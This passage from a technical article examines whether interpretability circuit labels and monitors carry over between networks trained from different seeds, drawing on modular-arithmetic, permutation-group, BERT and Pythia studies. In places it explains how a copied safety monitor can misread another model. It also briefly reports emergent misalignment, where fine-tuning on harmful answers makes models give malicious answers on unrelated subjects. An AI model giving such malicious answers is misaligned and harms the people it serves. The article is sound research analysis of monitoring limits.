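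| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | At 210° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 150°, 270° | At 210° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | At the centre | 1 | 0 |

Doubling either 30° or 210° gives 60°, the angle of 2. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The pairs in 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, although their answers are 8 and 10, so the network can't use this circle to tell the three sums apart.

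A pizza network therefore needs more frequencies. One remedy is a companion circle with w doubled to 60°, where 10 and 4 both sit at 240°. The opposite direction, 60°, is the angle of 2 on the original circle. Zhong and colleagues found such companion circles in a trained pizza network, although by the end of training they contributed little to its predictions. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and circles with different frequencies are weak at different pairs. Keeping only one circle of the pizza network's embeddings cut its accuracy to 32.8%. With three circles it scored 91.4%, while a clock network still scored 100%.

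### Clock labels on a pizza network

Suppose someone labels the parts of an ideal clock network and then applies the labels to an ideal pizza network.

| Label from the clock network | What is true of the pizza network |
|---|---|
| The embeddings place the numbers on circles | The same |
| The attention layer multiplies the two inputs | The attention layer adds them, and the MLP does the non-linear step |
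| After attention, the angle gives the sum | The angle gives half the sum, sometimes with an extra half turn |
| Every frequency works equally well for every pair | Each frequency fails for pairs that are nearly opposite on its circle |
| The output weights compare the result with each possible answer | The same |

A monitor that reads the answer from the angle after attention would be right about all four example pairs in the clock network. In the pizza network, it would read 1 + 1 as 1, and both 8 + 6 and 5 + 9 as 7. For 10 + 4, there would be no angle to read. Someone who knew they were monitoring a pizza network could fix the monitor for most pairs by doubling the angle. These errors follow from the formulas; Zhong and colleagues did not run such a monitor.

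The mistake of taking a pizza network for a clock could also be hard to notice. Fitted to the logits of a pizza network one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula still explained 75%. Most of that 75% comes from overlap between the formulas, since the clock formula would explain about 80% even on a perfect pizza network. A researcher who expected a clock and tried no other formula could easily put the unexplained 25% down to noise.

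### Which networks use which algorithm?

To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which always gives both tokens the same weight. Their "gradient symmetricity" score measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as a small change to the embedding of b. The two effects are equal in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, but generally differ in the clock algorithm, which multiplies them. The score was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

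Another score, "distance irrelevance", is the spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. With each network reduced to a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

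They then trained many networks with varying mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm switched quite sharply from pizza to clock. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share of ordinary attention, probably because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. The switch also occurred with a different activation function and with separate embeddings for the two inputs.

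Architecture does not reliably predict the algorithm, though. After several tries, the researchers trained a network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 whose scores were typical of the pizza algorithm (0.156 for distance irrelevance and 99.5% for gradient symmetricity). Other networks had intermediate scores, which suggests that they use the clock algorithm for some frequencies and the pizza algorithm for others. Clock labels would be right for only some of the circles in such a network.

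Many networks may implement neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had embeddings that counted as circular, and for networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so the excluded networks may include clocks and pizzas with less regular circles. Still, if a predictor were trained only on clocks and pizzas with regular circles, most of these networks would be unlike its training examples.

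### From addition to permutations

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. Another example is S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes training a network on a random 40% of the pairs in S5 and testing it on the other 8,640. The test pairs are new combinations of rearrangements the network has already seen, so it has to learn the rule to get them right.

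Chughtai and colleagues based their case for weak universality on networks trained on tasks of this kind. They proposed a single algorithm for every group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, then multiplies the result by ρ(c⁻¹) for each candidate answer c. The logit for c is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). The trace is largest when that matrix is the identity, which happens when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

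A group's irreducible representations are the basic ones from which all its others are built. S5 has several, including the sign representation, which is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Of its 128 neurons, 7 used the sign representation, 119 used the standard representation and 2 never fired.

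They also trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found that the algorithm fitted all of them. However, 50 networks trained on S5 from different seeds did not all learn the same representations. Most learned two, typically sign and standard, but some learned more, and the order in which the representations appeared also varied. Transformers consistently learned fewer than MLPs, despite having more parameters. These results support weak but not strong universality. The description "multiply the matrices and take the trace" applies to every network in the study, but a claim about which neurons handle the standard representation applies only to networks that learned it.

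### Two explanations of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They think each neuron tests one simple fact about the answer.

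For example, a neuron can test whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. This happens if the rearrangement that acts first moves object 1 to some place m, and the second moves whatever is at m to place 5. The neuron adds two numbers. One depends only on where the first rearrangement puts object 1, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for the five possible places. The other depends only on which place the second rearrangement sends to place 5, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the same places. The numbers cancel exactly when the places match, so a nonzero total rules out the move from 1 to 5. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

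A smaller group inside S5, the group of all rearrangements of five objects, divides S5 into equal-sized blocks called cosets. For example, the rearrangements that put object 1 in a given place form a coset. Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the equivalent group for six objects. The two inputs to nearly every neuron were close to constant within each coset of some smaller group. When the researchers deleted the neurons that did not fit this pattern, 126 of the 128 S5 networks lost no accuracy.

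Stander and colleagues also tested predictions of the coset account by intervening on the networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers should ruin the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value should help because the network no longer discards negative totals, and the loss fell. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this last result. They also showed that the match between logits and traces would also arise if the network counted how many cosets contain both ab and c.

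This dispute is about how to label networks trained with the same recipe, and it can arise even if no two of them are mechanistically distinct. One researcher would label a neuron "helps to multiply the standard matrices" and another would label it "tests whether 1 goes to 5". The choice of label can affect whether a circuit counts as recurring across seeds. For one of the smaller groups, the coset neurons lined up with one representation in some runs and a different one in others. Those are different circuits on the matrix account but the same circuit on the coset account.

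*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but left out how the neurons work together. The standard representation assigns each rearrangement of five objects a 4 × 4 matrix that rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in the same way. Each neuron works with one pair of vectors from such a set, which gives it both properties that the earlier researchers had noticed. A full circuit needs every ordered pair, so 25 neurons are enough for a set of five vectors. Another representation also uses 4 × 4 matrices, but its smallest set has ten vectors and so needs 100 neurons. That would explain why the networks in the earlier study learned the standard representation more often.

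Wu and colleagues then tested each explanation by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the most the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which this difference is too small to change the answer. The researchers ran the program on 100 networks trained on S5 from different random starting weights. With the new explanation, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and gave no guarantee for roughly half. With the coset explanation alone, it gave no guarantee for any of them.

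Failure to get a guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the program has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves open. But when the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 really did depart from the new explanation. In some, for example, certain pairs of vectors were missing. This comes close to a direct measurement of how well a description transfers between seeds. All 100 networks had the two simpler properties, but the full account of how the neurons combine was true of only about half. (The program used fresh labels for each network's neurons, so the test says nothing about copying those labels from one network to another.)

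Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results again seemed to support it. A label transferred from one network to another can therefore pass tests like these even when it is wrong.

### One abstract algorithm?

By 2024 the case for universality in arithmetic looked weak, because researchers had found two algorithms for addition and disagreed about permutations. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that all of these are versions of one strategy, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

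A network can do something similar with circles, even if the modulus has no factors. Suppose the modulus is again 12 and the answer is 2. On the circle with w = 30°, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3, so neurons that respond to that region narrow the answer down to 1, 2 or 3. On the circle with w = 150°, the neighbours of 2 are 7 and 9, which leaves 2, 7 or 9. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number they counted in trained networks grew at about that rate.

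Their evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, constant and ordinary attention, and a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. In many of the MLPs, replacing every neuron with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100%. The later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b. To extend the idea to permutations, they rely on the coset study, since ordinary cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They conjecture that the idea holds for every group, but tested no groups between these two extremes.

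The clock and the pizza still differ, even though they share a common strategy. McCracken and colleagues describe that strategy as a template whose features networks can compute with "very different pizza or clock circuits". The template fits both networks in the label table above, but it doesn't specify whether the attention layer multiplies or adds.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the circuits are nearly the same. They looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons for one frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza algorithm. This happens because neurons that respond to a and b with identical waves can only pick up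 the sum of the two embeddings. They conclude that the true clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and compared them by the input pair that made each neuron fire most strongly. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the distributions of these pairs were only 0.034 apart for networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 from the distribution for MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

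But the two kinds of attention are not identical, and even the small distance was statistically significant. When the same researchers compared the networks by gradient symmetricity, the distance was 0.78, which they class as very strong, although some networks of different kinds had similar scores. They also found a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks that respond to a + b directly, and they describe attention as a weak non-linear layer. The safest reading is that clock and pizza are two ends of a range, and that networks with ordinary attention are closer to the pizza end than their name suggests. If so, the label "the attention layer multiplies the two inputs" was already doubtful for the network it came from, and part of its failure to transfer would come from the labelling.

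The networks that receive the embeddings side by side differ more clearly. They keep the positions of a and b separate, so the points form a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened torus, count both as the same family, and take this as support for universality. But flattening loses information. On the disc for w = 30°, 10 + 4 and 1 + 7 are the same point, and swapping a and b doesn't change the point. A monitor that reads a from the torus would therefore not work on the disc, even after a change of coordinates.

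### Labels on particular neurons

Even if two networks share the algorithm and the geometry, labels on their individual neurons may not match. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons on addition with modulus 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that frequencies compete within each neuron and that its random starting weights determine which one wins. A label such as "this neuron has frequency 3" would therefore be right only by chance for the same neuron in a network trained from a new seed. The rule that each neuron's output wave has twice the phase of its input wave does carry over.

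The account of single-frequency neurons is best supported for wide networks. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) showed that a network with one hidden neuron need not settle on a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues also saw extra frequencies in the neurons of narrow networks, though less often as width increased.

The labels can fail to transfer even when two networks start from identical weights. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained pairs of networks on addition with modulus 31, using the same data and starting weights but different learning rules. One rule was standard training with Adam, a common optimiser. The other first rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron in a layer. Both networks learned the same circle-based computation, with test accuracies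 of 99.8% under the standard rule and 97.6% under the other. But the standard rule spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of the layer's 256 neurons, while the other spread it over 254. Under the standard rule, about 84 neurons had almost no influence on the next layer, so a researcher would probably label them as outside the circuit. The other network had no such neurons, so about a third of the layer's membership labels would be wrong if applied to it.

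## Why does training settle on different mechanisms for the same task?

Training changes a network's weights to reduce a loss, and the loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training data. Any mechanism that produces the right outputs gets the same low loss. Modular addition has only a few thousand possible inputs, so a clock network and a pizza network can give the same answers for all of them. Most tasks have far more possible inputs than any training set covers, so two networks can give the same outputs on the training data and different outputs on other inputs.

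More than one solution can fit the same training data, and these solutions may behave differently on other data, a problem that *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls underspecification. Which solution a network learns depends on its starting weights, the order of the data, its architecture, any penalties added to the loss, and whether the data contains an easy shortcut.

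### Two rules for the same brackets

Suppose a network has to decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested. It could check that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match. Or it could just count the opening and closing brackets and see whether the totals are equal, which is a shortcut. The two rules often agree:

| String | Equal totals? | Properly nested? | Role in the experiment |
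|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
| (()(( | No | No | Training |
|)(() | Yes | No | Test only |

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on a million strings like those in the first two rows, so nothing in the data favoured either rule. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kinds. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like the one in the third row. One cluster of networks rejected most of these strings, as the nesting rule requires, and another accepted nearly all.

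A small third cluster of networks classified the unusual strings by their first bracket alone. These networks can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a leftover circuit that was useful early in training, and that the finished network suppresses this circuit on ordinary strings but not on unusual ones.

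One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two- and three-layer networks learned either nesting or counting, depending on their settings and seed. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made nesting more common in two-layer networks and counting more common in three-layer ones. So which rule is "simpler" depends on the network.

### Simplicity and the training data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to describe how simplicity can affect the choice. To a first approximation, each solution has a score

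n × ℓ + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the average loss and λ measures complexity. The theory favours the solution with the lower score. With invented numbers, let a simple solution have a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 20, and let a complex one have a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30. With 1,000 examples, the scores are about 648 and 707, so the simple solution wins despite its higher loss. The complex one takes over at about 9,100 examples.

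The simpler of two solutions with equal loss always scores better. If simplicity alone mattered, networks that differed only in their seeds would nearly always learn the same mechanism, unless the candidates were almost equally simple. But the theory describes Bayesian inference, which covers all possible settings of the weights, whereas a training run follows one path from a random start and may never come near the simplest solution.

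Training data can influence which mechanism a model learns even when it doesn't directly test the choice. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions. A network can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules move "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but they produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but the first-auxiliary rule starts it with "Doesn't".

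The question examples in training fit both rules. Qin and colleagues varied a second task, in which the network repeats a statement. When none of the statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them did, most seeds learned it. In both cases, every network scored 100% on ordinary questions.

With mixtures of the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs kept swinging between rules, while those that settled ended at either 0% or 100% on the sentences that separate the rules. When the statements all had a clause in the middle, the outcome depended on the number of sentence structures. Networks memorised the structures when there were fewer than five, trained unstably with 5 to 20, and reliably learned the correct rule with 50 or more. So the seed matters most when the data only weakly favours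 one rule. If a target model's training data strongly favours the same rule as the source model's, there is more reason to expect a shared strategy, though different circuits could still carry it out.

### Mechanistic mode connectivity

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) compare models' mechanisms by changing the causes of an input. They assume that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, produce each image. An intervention changes only one factor. A model is invariant to the intervention if its loss does not rise, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. For example, a model that recognises cows by their shape is invariant to a change of background, but one that recognises them by the grass is not.

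The researchers then asked whether this kind of similarity shows up in the weights. One can blend two networks of the same design by averaging their weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from the first network to the second. The two networks are linearly connected if the loss at each point on the line is no higher than the average of their own losses, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. If their losses are 0.1 and 0.3, the halfway network must have a loss of at most 0.2. A loss above this limit is called a barrier.

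A barrier can also separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v computes the same function with u = v = 1 as with u = v = −1, but halfway between these settings both weights are 0, so every output is 0. Lubana and colleagues therefore conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected even after allowing for such symmetries, they are mechanistically dissimilar. They proved this only for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified kind of data.

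They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For one network, they added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to the images, in a position that gave away the right answer. Moving the boxes at random sharply reduced that network's accuracy but did not change the other's. The straight line between the two networks had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match, but they easily found curved paths without one.

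They also tested whether further training removes a reliance on the box. They trained networks on data in which 60% of the images had a box, then fine-tuned them (continued training) on 2,500 images without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the mechanism. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new weights and trains the network to represent images similarly whether or not they have a box.

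| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the matching position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

In the last row, the "right" answer is the one the box indicates. The two networks are only 1.6 percentage points apart on images without boxes, so a benchmark without boxes would not reveal that one mostly follows the box and the other ignores it.

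Shared invariance is a coarser standard than sameness of computation. If two models respond differently to an intervention, they compute different functions, and reordering components or changing coordinates can't make them the same. Models that are dissimilar in Lubana and colleagues' sense are therefore mechanistically distinct if they do the same task on ordinary inputs. But two models can be invariant to all the same changes and still be mechanistically distinct. If one network checks a list for duplicates by sorting and another by counting, and both always answer correctly, they will respond alike to every change in the list. Comparing invariances can therefore reveal that a label may not transfer between two models, but can't establish that it will.

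Linear connection doesn't guarantee similarity either. Lubana and colleagues point out that dissimilar models can sometimes be linearly connected if their mechanisms are about equally complex, though they regard such cases as mainly theoretical.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Language models had already shown the same pattern without any planted cue. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

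The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which models that rely on shortcuts score poorly. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will conclude that it does.

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs where matching words mislead | 5% | 28% | 55% |
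| Of these, pairs with subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, pairs with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |

Any two runs also gave the same answer on 93.1% of MNLI examples, on average. Even the best runs were not very good on the misleading pairs, where guessing would score 50%. McCoy and colleagues think that the loss has many equally favorable low points, so small random differences decide where a run ends up.

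Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended these models two at a time. The five that did best on the misleading pairs were well connected to each other, and so were the five that did worst, but there were barriers between the two groups. The researchers then sorted the models into two clusters using only the barriers in the ordinary MNLI loss, and a model's cluster predicted how well it did on the misleading pairs. Models in the smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger cluster were sensitive to syntax, though they often used syntactic shortcuts. The researchers also fine-tuned other copies of BERT to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. These models formed clusters too, which predicted how well they did on question pairs with rearranged words.

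These clusters probably aren't just an effect of neuron order. Juneja and colleagues ran a standard matching procedure and found the neurons already aligned, although the procedure could have missed a better arrangement. The strategies were not perfectly separate, since models near the edge of one cluster behaved a little more like those in the other. The clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy.

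Neither study located the circuits responsible, so the claim that circuit labels from one BERT run would fail on another is an inference. Two runs could contain the same components for matching words and for parsing syntax, and differ only in how much each contributes to the answer. A label such as "this head compares the words of the two sentences" would then be true of both runs, but a label calling the head decisive would be true of only one.

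### How a run commits to a strategy

Juneja and colleagues followed models through training on the question-matching task. Models near the edge of the poorer cluster sometimes moved into the better one, but those in the middle of either cluster became more firmly settled there. Researchers might therefore be able to predict a model's final strategy from an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training).

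*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found similar splits in transformers trained to add numbers and then tested on longer numbers than they saw in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, depending on the seed. A researcher who trains one model at each size could mistake a lucky seed for a sudden effect of scale.

The random seed seems to matter most when a rule is barely learnable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports repeated runs of generative models on data that follows a parity rule (whether a count is odd or even). With an easier version of the rule, the runs learned it at about the same time. With a harder one, three runs of a GPT-style model started to learn it between about 2,000 and 20,000 steps. Of three runs of a diffusion transformer, a type of model that generates data by removing noise, two learned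 the rule and one increasingly memorised its training data instead. The run that memorised might have no parity-computing circuit to label.

Large language models also provide some evidence about why one solution wins. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers sometimes makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) shows that models can learn to confine their misbehavior to the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. This fits the idea that training tends toward simpler solutions. The effect is delicate, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. The paper also finds only limited evidence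 that emergent misalignment has a stable signature inside the model, which a transferred monitor would need.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI has to study training itself. They say most circuit research describes one finished model, often at a single checkpoint, so it can't show which details would recur if someone trained the model again. They want researchers to look for descriptions that hold across training runs, and to test explanations by intervening in training. For example, they cite work that altered the point in training at which a language model developed its internal syntactic structure, which confirmed that this structure led to a later jump in grammatical ability.

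Their argument is persuasive for supervised circuit methods, because researchers need to know which labels are stable before training on them. Li and colleagues could train 270 networks because the networks were tiny, but retraining a leading language model hundreds of times to see which circuits recur would take so much compute that nobody is going to do it. Early checkpoints provide evidence with less compute, but the developer may be the only one who has them.

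### Labels on unusual inputs

Equal benchmark scores are therefore a poor reason to apply one model's circuit labels to another. Benchmarks usually resemble the training data, on which the different mechanisms produce the same outputs. Their outputs are most likely to differ in rare situations that neither training nor testing covered, which is where a monitor for dangerous cognition matters most.

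The bracket networks show that a label can fail even within a single model. Li and colleagues forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly, which removes whatever pattern it has learned. This reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on unusual strings, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Some heads that track nesting helped the network apply the nesting rule. Others made it worse at applying the rule, even though networks that had them usually followed it. About a quarter of the heads of this second type also reversed their preference on unusual strings and attended to the positions they should have ignored. Someone who labelled these heads by patching on ordinary strings could easily get their roles wrong.

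But one prediction in the same experiment did transfer. Li and colleagues could use attention patterns on ordinary strings alone to predict which rule a network would follow on unusual ones, including in held-out networks. The predictor worked across networks with different mechanisms because its training examples included both rules and each network's behaviour on strings where the rules give different answers. For a large language model, researchers usually have neither a population of retrained copies nor a list of the rules it might have learned.

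## What differs when only the random seed changes?

Changing the random seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to a language model, because the architecture, the data and the training recipe all stay the same. If circuit labels fail even then, they are unlikely to do better across bigger changes. Two runs sometimes behave differently on unusual inputs, as the copies of BERT did. But runs that behave alike can still differ inside, in three ways that need different repairs:

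| Difference between source and target | Effect on a copied label | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The same parts in another order | "Head 9.9" refers to the wrong head | Match each part to its counterpart |
| The same information in other coordinates | A direction in the residual stream now stands for something else | Rotate the activations |
| A different division of labour or a different computation | There may be no part that fits the label | Label the target afresh |

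Only the difference in the last row can make two models mechanistically distinct.

### Swapping hidden units

An MLP block computes W_out σ(W_in x). The matrix W_in turns the residual stream vector x into one value per neuron, σ is a non-linear function applied to each value separately, and W_out turns the results into a vector that the block adds to the stream. Suppose that after σ, neuron 1 has the value 3 and output weights (1, 0), while neuron 2 has the value 5 and output weights (0, 2). The block adds 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 2) = (3, 10) to the stream. If the neurons swap places, along with their input and output weights, the two terms change order but the total is still (3, 10).

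For any number of neurons, let P be a matrix that reorders them. Then

(W_out Pᵀ) σ(P W_in x) = W_out Pᵀ P σ(W_in x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

P can move outside σ because σ applies the same function to every neuron, and PᵀP is the identity because Pᵀ restores the neurons' original order. The same reasoning applies to attention heads within a layer.

### Rotating the residual stream

Let R be a rotation of the residual stream. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with RW, and every matrix V that reads from it with VRᵀ. The embedding now writes Rx where it used to write x. The first layer reads

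(VRᵀ)(Rx) = Vx

which is exactly what it read before, so its internal calculation is unchanged. Its new write matrix rotates the result, and the stream is again R times its old value. The same step works for every later layer, and the last matrix undoes the rotation and produces the old logits.

The hidden neurons of an MLP can't be rotated in this way, because σ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would mix their values first. The neurons can be reordered, but each one's value is meaningful whatever coordinates the stream uses.

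The argument so far leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Some models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. This value depends only on the vector's length, which rotations don't change, so the division preserves the symmetry. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which breaks the symmetry, but moving the gains into the read matrices that follow restores it.

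GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation, so some rotations change what the network computes. For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). A quarter turn takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1), but the same quarter turn takes (1, −1) to (1, 1). The rotations that don't change the computation are those that keep the direction along which all coordinates are equal fixed. In a stream with 512 dimensions, the other 511 can still be rotated freely, so LayerNorm does little to keep two seeds in the same coordinates.

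### A copied direction in two dimensions

Suppose the source model has a two-dimensional residual stream that represents "this name is repeated" along (1, 0) and "this text is French" along (0, 1). A monitor for repeated names reads the first coordinate. If a name is repeated with strength 3 and the text is French with strength 2, the vector is (3, 2) and the monitor correctly reads 3.

Suppose the target is the same model after a quarter turn. Repetition now lies along (0, 1) and French along (−1, 0), so the same input gives (−2, 3). The copied monitor reads −2, which is the French signal with its sign reversed, and it no longer detects repetition. Turning the target's vector back by a quarter turn gives (3, 2), and the monitor works again.

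In more dimensions, a copied direction usually picks up very little of any one feature. The cosine similarity between a direction and a randomly rotated copy of it (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is typically around 1/√d in a d-dimensional stream. With 512 dimensions that is about 0.04, so the monitor would keep about 4% of its signal, mixed with small amounts of other features.

### Nine seeds of Pythia-70m

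McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that EleutherAI had trained from different seeds. The test used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder reconstructs the activation by adding up the features' directions, weighted by those strengths.

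McCann trained a separate SAE on the model from each seed and compared the decoder directions. In intermediate layers, at least 99% of features matched a feature from another seed with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. Researchers have often taken results like these as evidence that models learn the same features.

Next, McCann applied the SAE from seed 1 to the activations of the other eight and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always giving the average activation. At the worst of the seven places measured in the network, the average score was −2.11, meaning that the squared error was more than three times that of always giving the average. Scores were negative from the end of the third layer onwards.

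McCann then ran two seeds on the same batch of text, found the rotation that brought their activations closest together, and applied the SAE again:

| Measure (range over the seven places) | Without the rotation | With the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a feature's activity on the two seeds | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
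| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

One rotation therefore restores the reconstruction almost completely. It restores the individual features much less, and circuit labels depend on those features. The label "fires on legal citations" is useful in a model trained with another seed only if the feature also fires on legal citations in that model.

Reconstruction is also an easier test than it looks. On a small bracket-matching transformer that McCann studied alongside Pythia, the SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A high score shows that two sets of activations have roughly the same overall shape after rotation, but not that the same features are active on the same words.

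The fitted rotations look random. The distance between a rotation R and no rotation is √(2d − 2 tr R), where d is the number of dimensions and tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation tr R is close to 0, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The average over Pythia's fitted rotations was 31.99, and their other statistics also matched those of random rotations. This is good evidence that the seeds have no coordinates in common, but weaker evidence that they share a computation, since a rotation fitted to two unrelated sets of activations would probably look random too.

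### Can the directions match if the coordinates do not?

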